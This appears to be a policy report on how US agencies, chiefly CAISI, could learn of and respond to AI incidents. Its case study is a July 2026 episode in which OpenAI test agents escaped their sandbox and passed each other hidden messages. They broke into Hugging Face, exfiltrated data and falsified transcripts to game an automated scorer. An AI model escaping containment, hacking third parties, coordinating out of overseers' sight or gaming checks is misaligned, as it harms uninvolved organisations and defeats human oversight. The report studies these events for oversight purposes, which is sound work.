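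"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the administration treated two companies in June and July 2026. Whether it is still accurate depends on what officials do when a company refuses, and the seven pages that might explain this are secret. Conner wants Congress to grant the government such a power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

### What the order offers after harm has occurred

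Very little of the order applies once a model has hurt someone, because the testing provisions all concern the period before release. They don't require a developer to report an incident, preserve evidence or let anyone examine the model again. If the model had already gone through the review, the government would know roughly how well it could hack and which partners had it. That could save time in the first hours if the NSA shared this information with whoever was responding.

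The job of the Treasury's clearinghouse is to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. If a model broke into a company through a previously unknown flaw, the clearinghouse could help other organizations fix the same flaw, but it has no role in examining or restraining the model. Participation is voluntary, and the government's index listed no record of the terms.

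CISA has a stronger tool in its binding operational directives, which the order told it to issue within 30 days to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems. These directives bind federal agencies, so CISA could use one to make an agency patch its servers, but not to make an AI company shut down a model.

The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can compel a company to produce evidence, which CAISI cannot do. But the order creates no new crimes, and its section on prosecution is aimed at "criminal actors". The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it applies much more clearly to a criminal who uses an AI agent to hack a bank than to a developer whose model escapes during a test.

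The order doesn't exclude internal models, since a developer can ask the NSA about a model still under development. But the access period is timed from a planned release to trusted partners, so internal models can go without government testing, as they can under the developer agreements. The reported instruction to submit nearly finished versions makes early access even less likely. This is a serious gap, because the July 2026 intrusion involved an unreleased model.

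A reported restriction on employees' access to models might narrow the gap. According to an Axios report quoted by Nolan, submitted models would sit in high-security environments during the 30 days, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to limit their use of the model. But "employees" could equally mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risks when the government receives a model. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would apply only to models that the company chose to submit, and only for up to 30 days.

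## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, day by day

In July 2026, OpenAI's models spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took another week to realize it. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. Its dates are usually more reliable than those in earlier accounts, because OpenAI had by then spent five weeks going through its logs. But the report comes from the company whose models did the damage, and it includes very little about contacts with the government. Hugging Face, Reuters and letters from members of Congress are better sources on those contacts.

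The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards for the test. The other was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on Sol.

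ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. ExploitGym's creators think some are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

### May to July 7: the early alerts

Agents in OpenAI's research systems had already reached the internet without permission on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

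On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked an internal system offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the system, and on July 6 OpenAI reported a flaw in the underlying software to its maker, JFrog. Testing resumed on July 7.

Several OpenAI employees therefore knew that agents had been going out of bounds, and JFrog knew about one flaw. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the agents' behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's account of these weeks mentions no contact with a public body. An evaluator from CAISI might have taken the signs more seriously, but only if OpenAI had thought them worth sharing.

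### July 8 to 10: out of the test environment

On July 8, agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. OpenAI's log records the first outside connection at 00:06 UTC that day, which was still the afternoon of July 7 in California. But *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters article carried by CTech, dates the escape attempt to around July 9, and Hugging Face's reconstruction also begins on July 9.

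The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave one another messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack became possible on July 10, when one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the rest.

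Nobody at either company appears to have known about any of this at the time, so nobody told Hugging Face or the government. OpenAI's chronology lists no security alert between July 7, when testing restarted, and July 19.

### July 11 to 13: inside Hugging Face

Early on Saturday, July 11, agents extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. That afternoon they began running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they expanded their access from one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

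Hugging Face later reconstructed the campaign action by action and published its timeline on July 27. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
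| July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The total is 17,613 actions, usually rounded to 17,600. More than a quarter of them took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into the production systems, so the figure covers the whole campaign and overstates the activity inside Hugging Face.

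The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and placed some of what they took in public repositories. They also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached the live product.

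Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Many companies build products on those files, so this limited the harm to others. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials while its staff worked around the clock.

Other organizations suffered smaller intrusions. On July 28 OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. That day, the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers' assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal said its own platform remained secure.

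Accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither explanation involves malice toward Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

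Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, had flagged the compromise. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that it didn't notice until Monday. It also said it had changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", so the weekend had probably delayed its response.

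### July 13 to 16: Hugging Face goes to law enforcement

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. It considered that the system might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models. Their requests contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked them. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

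By then Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to "law enforcement agencies", according to its own disclosure, which didn't name them. No one had yet traced the attack to OpenAI. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened a formal investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters article contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them.

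So the first public body to hear about the intrusion was the FBI, which heard from Hugging Face itself. Neither had much reason to call CAISI at that point, because as far as they could tell, unknown people had used AI to commit a crime, and CAISI doesn't investigate crimes.

### July 17 to 20: OpenAI finds the source

OpenAI dates its first contact with Hugging Face to July 17, when it asked, as a customer and possible victim, whether the break-in had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the first contact on July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Reuters reported that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around July 20, but its sources may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility. The technical report's date of July 17 is preferable.

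Two days later, at 12:03 Universal Time on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Agents, some of them running on a different internal model, were breaking into more of the company's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. This timing is consistent with the account of Reuters' sources, who said that staff found clues in internal logs that weekend. OpenAI says it had still seen no connection with Hugging Face.

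OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on July 20. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after discovering the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible.

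This mostly settles who detected what first. In its statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on July 19, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems about six days earlier, without OpenAI's help. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to find out what had happened was about a later break-in inside its own network, and OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents had been quiet that Sunday.

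OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention informing any public body on these days. The FBI had presumably received Hugging Face's report at least four days earlier, but without OpenAI's name in it.

### July 21 to 31: the announcement and the officials

OpenAI publicly took responsibility on Tuesday, July 21, calling the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would now withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

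The first known White House contact came to light two days later, on July 23, when an official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official apparently did not say who had briefed Kratsios or when. OpenAI, the FBI or his own staff could have briefed him, possibly before the public announcement.

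Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken with OpenAI employees after the announcement. Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished the article that quotes him.

OpenAI was also seeking the administration's approval to release its most powerful model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July to press for it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described that model as the one that had just hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said on July 28 that no model it planned to release had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. It later said, however, that a model behind the July 19 activity inside its own network came from the same family as Astra, its next release. Officials reviewing Astra would have had good reason to ask about that, but no public record shows whether they did.

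On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, they expressed concern that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). By then, OpenAI had shut down the internal model.

### August: the outside reviews

OpenAI chose three outside organizations to examine what had happened. CrowdStrike, a large security company, checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done on OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often retain experts this way after a security breach, partly to keep the findings confidential. Hugging Face hired its own forensic specialists, whom it did not name.

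The other two were METR and Redwood Research, nonprofit groups that study the risks of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them for a review. They agreed on the terms on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's.

The terms of the review gave OpenAI a lot of control. OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. That period left out the first unauthorized internet access in May and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI. The reviewers had seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. The terms excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security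 breach and the quality of the company's investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it cut some details about how it had trained and used the internal model.

The reviewers couldn't run that model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on what the company gave them. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

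Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accurately called the reviewers "hand-picked", but they deserve more credit than that suggests. Their only payment was free use of Sol, which they valued at about $400,000, and they described the limits of their work at length. They also published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer. The main weakness was that OpenAI decided which questions the reviewers could ask. A government evaluator that needs a company's consent could easily end up in the same position.

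On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent OpenAI a letter with 23 numbered questions, many in several parts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether OpenAI had shared any information about the incident with law enforcement or government agencies, and whether it had told CISA about the software flaws its models had found. They also wanted the logs made public.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. It described new restrictions on its tests but did not include the logs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not answered the question about law enforcement and government agencies: "Your response names none." By late August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI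 a subpoena, which is harder to ignore than a letter from a member of Congress, and other states had made their own requests.

### CAISI's part

There is no public record that anyone notified CAISI of the intrusion, that CAISI asked OpenAI for access to the models or logs, or that it made a public statement about the incident. This is surprising because, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, Trump had told CAISI to work with leading AI developers to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". Hugging Face is a private company, and the risk came from OpenAI, which had been working with CAISI for almost two years.

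But the silence is weak evidence that CAISI did nothing. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the office to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing is a little-known site, but CAISI did stop publishing. If CAISI had examined the internal model in late July, the public might well not have heard about it.

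OpenAI's accounts don't settle the matter either. When the company described its response, it listed its lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no public body. Yet the White House says Kratsios was briefed, and Lutnick had asked him that spring to help manage CAISI, so someone with a say in running the office knew about the incident by July 23. It is unknown whether he involved CAISI's staff.

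It is also unclear whether CAISI had tested either model before the intrusion. It may well have seen GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had reportedly submitted its latest model by late June. CAISI is much less likely to have seen the internal model, which did most of the damage. The developer agreements may not cover internal models, and only a small number of OpenAI's own staff used this one.

Even if someone had called CAISI, it may not have had a procedure to follow. Two months before the intrusion, Raunak of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon of CAISI gave a talk on AI incident management subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space". The federal guidance on such incidents came out in October.

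A call to the government would probably have been voluntary. The intrusion likely fell below the thresholds in existing reporting laws, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

The public record is clearer for Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's July 21 statement cites the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol but does not mention CAISI. On August 4, the institute disclosed that agents running on Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during its cybersecurity tests. Like CAISI, it depends on OpenAI's cooperation for much of its access, but it could tell the public what it had found.

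## Finding out: who must report an incident, and to whom

CAISI can't see into a developer's network, so it relies on others to report incidents, and no federal law requires AI developers to do so. IAPS found no federal requirement to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. The nearest federal law, passed in 2022, directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. But that duty applies to the organization that was broken into, which reports to CISA, not CAISI. California's data breach law likewise applies to the company that was hacked. In a case like the July 2026 intrusion, laws of this kind require the victim to report the incident, but not the developer.

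California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents to state officials. Those officials may pass the reports on to the federal government but don't have to.

### The federal reporting rule

The federal government once tried to collect reports from AI developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training very large models (those needing more than 10^26 computing operations). The companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the results of their safety tests. The order is no longer in force, but Illinois uses the same threshold, as the law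 firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

Under the order, Commerce also had to require reports from owners of very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a quarterly reporting rule to carry out both requirements. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and there is no sign that the bureau finalized the rule.

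This was a smaller loss for incident response than it might seem, because the order covered what companies were building and how it performed in tests. It didn't require a company to notify anyone when a test went wrong. A quarterly report covering July 2026 would not have been due until after the end of September.

The rule would have helped more before the incident, because it covered a model from training onward, whether or not the company planned to release it. If OpenAI's internal model was above the threshold, Commerce would probably have known in June 2026 that the model existed and how it had done in safety tests. Under the developer agreements, CAISI may not have known either of these things.

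### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Five days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

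All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
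- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

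The laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so internal models count. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The state laws go further here than the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements, which define access in terms of a model's release.

The laws differ mainly in how soon an incident must be reported and to whom. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

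| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
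| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Federal route | State may forward the report | State may forward the report | State may forward the report |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The company must then tell an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. CAISI has no jurisdiction over such incidents, so a company would have little reason to report to it.

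The penalties for failing to report are small for the companies that face them. California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but the fines apply only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A company might still report to avoid a public lawsuit by an attorney general, which could do more damage than the fine.

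The reports can be very short. A company has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing the incident. The laws don't require it to attach logs or let anyone examine the model. In California, companies file through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report itself, although the state is only required to review reports from developers.

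### How a state report could reach CAISI

None of the laws mentions CAISI or sets a deadline for sending a report to the federal government. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they forward anything. New York gives its office more freedom and also lets it forward large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which they must submit, usually every three months. The forwarding clauses in California and Illinois don't cover those summaries.

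Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They argue that assessments of internal models are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and that states often lack the resources and expertise to act on it. This seems right, and CAISI is an obvious place to send that information because it already has evaluators and access to classified settings. But a state official who had never dealt with CAISI might well send a report about hacking to the FBI or CISA.

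CAISI could also become the recipient of incident reports through a provision in the state laws. Each law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can choose to follow the federal document instead, and breaking it then violates state law. In principle, CAISI could write voluntary guidance telling developers to report incidents to it within 72 hours, and a state could make that guidance binding on any developer that opted in. New York would still require a copy of each report. In Illinois, the guidance would also have to require independent audits.

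This would be an odd way to get a reporting rule, and both the administration and the states would have to cooperate. The October 2026 guidance is at least a start, since it includes a practice called "Notify Government".

An employee could also tell CAISI directly. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing certain dangers to "a federal authority", which would presumably include CAISI. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw the June 27 alarm at OpenAI would have had to decide whether an agent misbehaving in a hacking test met that standard, probably without knowing what the agents would do two weeks later.

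### What the deadlines would have been in July

If all three laws had been in force in July 2026 and the intrusion had qualified as a critical safety incident, the deadlines would have depended on what OpenAI knew and when. IAPS puts OpenAI's first evidence of the escape at July 18 or 19. OpenAI's technical report dates the alert in its research systems to July 19 and the link with Hugging Face to July 20.

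| Clock starts | New York and Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, the earlier of IAPS's dates | July 21 | August 2 |
| July 19, the alert inside OpenAI | July 22 | August 3 |
| July 20, the link with Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

July 20 is the best starting point for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI says it knew of no connection before then.

OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21, so it would have met all these deadlines by sending the states its public statement that day. The statement would also have given them more information than the laws required.

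None of the deadlines would have helped anyone stop the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13. The 72-hour reports would have come due eight to ten days after that, and California's about three weeks after. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI and told the public. All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report what they did.

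An earlier starting date would have made a much bigger difference. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. If that discovery had started a 72-hour clock, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. A state official might not have understood the importance of a July 8 report, but an evaluator at CAISI could have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing.

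But the July 5 episode hurt nobody outside OpenAI, and the state laws would require a report of it only if it met their conditions for deception. The case for a short deadline is therefore mostly a case for requiring reports of near misses too. Otherwise, a company could report a disaster within hours without having given the government any earlier warning that might have helped prevent it.

### Whether the intrusion counted as an incident

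IAPS judged that the intrusion probably fell below the thresholds of all three laws. Only California's SB 53 was in force at the time, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026).

Most of the definition is easy to rule out. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody is known to have stolen a model's weights. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and evade OpenAI's control, as the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but the harm was far too small to qualify. No estimate of the total cost to Hugging Face and the other victims appears to be public, but rebuilding servers and replacing credentials is unlikely to have cost $1 billion. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count toward that amount, except perhaps under the Illinois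 law.

That leaves deception, the one kind of event that is reportable before anyone gets hurt. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. Arnold and Llerena also think it arguably doesn't apply.

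They were less sure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and when the two wrote in July, there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reviewers from METR and Redwood Research have since found falsified transcripts, which strengthens the evidence of deception. A company lawyer could reply that the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, which isn't quite the same as a control or a monitor. But a person checking those transcripts for misbehavior would also have read the false entries.

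The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and they consider an intrusion with limited damage far from mass casualties. But the condition concerns risk and doesn't require the harm to have happened. Hundreds of agents worked together to break into a company that had nothing to do with the test, and their developer didn't notice for a week. This is at least some evidence that a worse incident is more likely than people had thought.

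IAPS is probably still right, because a company could defend a decision not to report, and a court would have to stretch the law's wording to punish it. But the case is less clear-cut than it looked in July. Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before the reviewers published their evidence of falsified transcripts, and the state doesn't seem to have reconsidered. Its emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

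The company is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and it holds nearly all the evidence. Arnold and Llerena think this is backwards, because a report is meant to give officials the information they need to judge the incident. They suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or show a security failure. The July 2026 intrusion would qualify on all three grounds.

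Such a rule would produce more reports, many of them about things that turn out not to matter. The burden seems tolerable if the form requires only a date and a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies send a bare notice while they are still containing an incident and add details later. For a testing office like CAISI, the bare notice is the most valuable part, because staff can learn from it which model to ask about.

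OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but after the intrusion it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Several federal bills would also set reporting deadlines.

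### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Without a duty to report, officials depend on what companies choose to tell them. OpenAI went public about the July 2026 intrusion a day after it understood what had happened. But it had little to gain by waiting, since Hugging Face had already gone public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

OpenAI may have told the government more in private. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. CAISI could have been one of those authorities, but OpenAI did not name any agency in its later reply to House members.

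The Australian government waited much longer to hear about an incident. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was between nine weeks and four months, depending on the exact dates. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

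It isn't clear when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it found the breach only in September, while going back through old logs, a 72-hour deadline would have informed Australia only a little sooner. If it knew in June, Australia would have heard at least two months sooner. But the American state laws would probably not have applied in either case, because a breach with minor effects falls below their thresholds, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

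According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it months later from Reuters. Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. SB 53 didn't require the companies to report any of these incidents.

The US government was also on the list. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites, and data from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to SEC systems. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents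 might intrude on government systems by accident.

OpenAI presented the disclosure as part of a continuing review of its models' unexpected behavior. That suggests it was finding old incidents as it went through its records, which would explain some of the delay. Most of the cases it had published by mid-October dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If the visits to government websites also took place in May or June, the public heard about them three to nearly five months later.

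Reading public web pages is much less serious than breaking into Hugging Face, and no sensible law would require an emergency call about it. But the agencies would presumably have wanted to know that some of their visitors were agents acting in ways their developer hadn't expected. The Census Bureau, like CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce. Unless OpenAI had told the bureau privately, its staff learned about the agents' visits from a company announcement.

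## Examining the model and warning others

Once CAISI knows about an incident, the next task is to find out what the model can do and warn the people it might harm. CAISI has the expertise for most of this. If the developer is willing, CAISI could take five steps, each of which depends on the developer in a different way.

| Step | What CAISI needs from the developer | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
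| Obtain the version involved | The model, with the same tools and the same reduced safeguards | CAISI can test only what any customer can buy |
| Repeat the behavior safely | Logs, the agents' instructions, the test itself, and staff who can explain them | CAISI has to guess the conditions from public accounts |
| Test a fix | The versions from before and after the repair | The developer alone decides whether the fix works |
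| Brief other agencies | Permission to share confidential details | CAISI can probably share its own earlier findings, but not new ones |
| Publish | Permission to disclose | CAISI can publish only what it learned from public access |

### Getting the model and repeating the behavior

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards in July 2026, so a tester with an ordinary paid account would have examined a version with stronger safeguards. The internal model, which did most of the damage, was not for sale, and after OpenAI shut it down, CAISI would have had to ask the company to restart it. Even the METR and Redwood reviewers were never able to run it. A developer can therefore cooperate substantially and still withhold the model access CAISI most needs.

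To reproduce what the model did, the evaluators would need the model and also details of which tasks the agents had, what tools they could use and how OpenAI had laid out the test network. Agents don't act the same way every time, and in July large numbers of them were working together. A single copy working alone might do nothing unusual.

They would also need somewhere safe to work, as an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given the AI agents in the test access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, and agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations. OpenAI writes that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents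 could and couldn't use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

One solution is to have other AI models simulate everything the agent touches, so that nothing it does reaches a real computer. AISI used this method in September. But an agent may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation, and a simulated network won't contain the real one's undiscovered flaws.

CAISI's work on Chinese models suggests how long an examination would take. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was narrower and faster. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the results came around July 23, according to the AISI blog.

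So a week is a reasonable guess for preliminary results on one kind of ability, and three weeks for fuller results. CAISI didn't need a developer's permission in either case, so negotiating access to an internal model would add time. Having results from earlier tests of the same model would save time.

### Testing a fix

A developer can repair the model, the environment around it, or both. CAISI is best prepared to check the model. It also knows how to check ordinary software, as the ChatGPT Agent case showed. But a test environment is part of a company's private infrastructure, and the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements with developers cover access to models.

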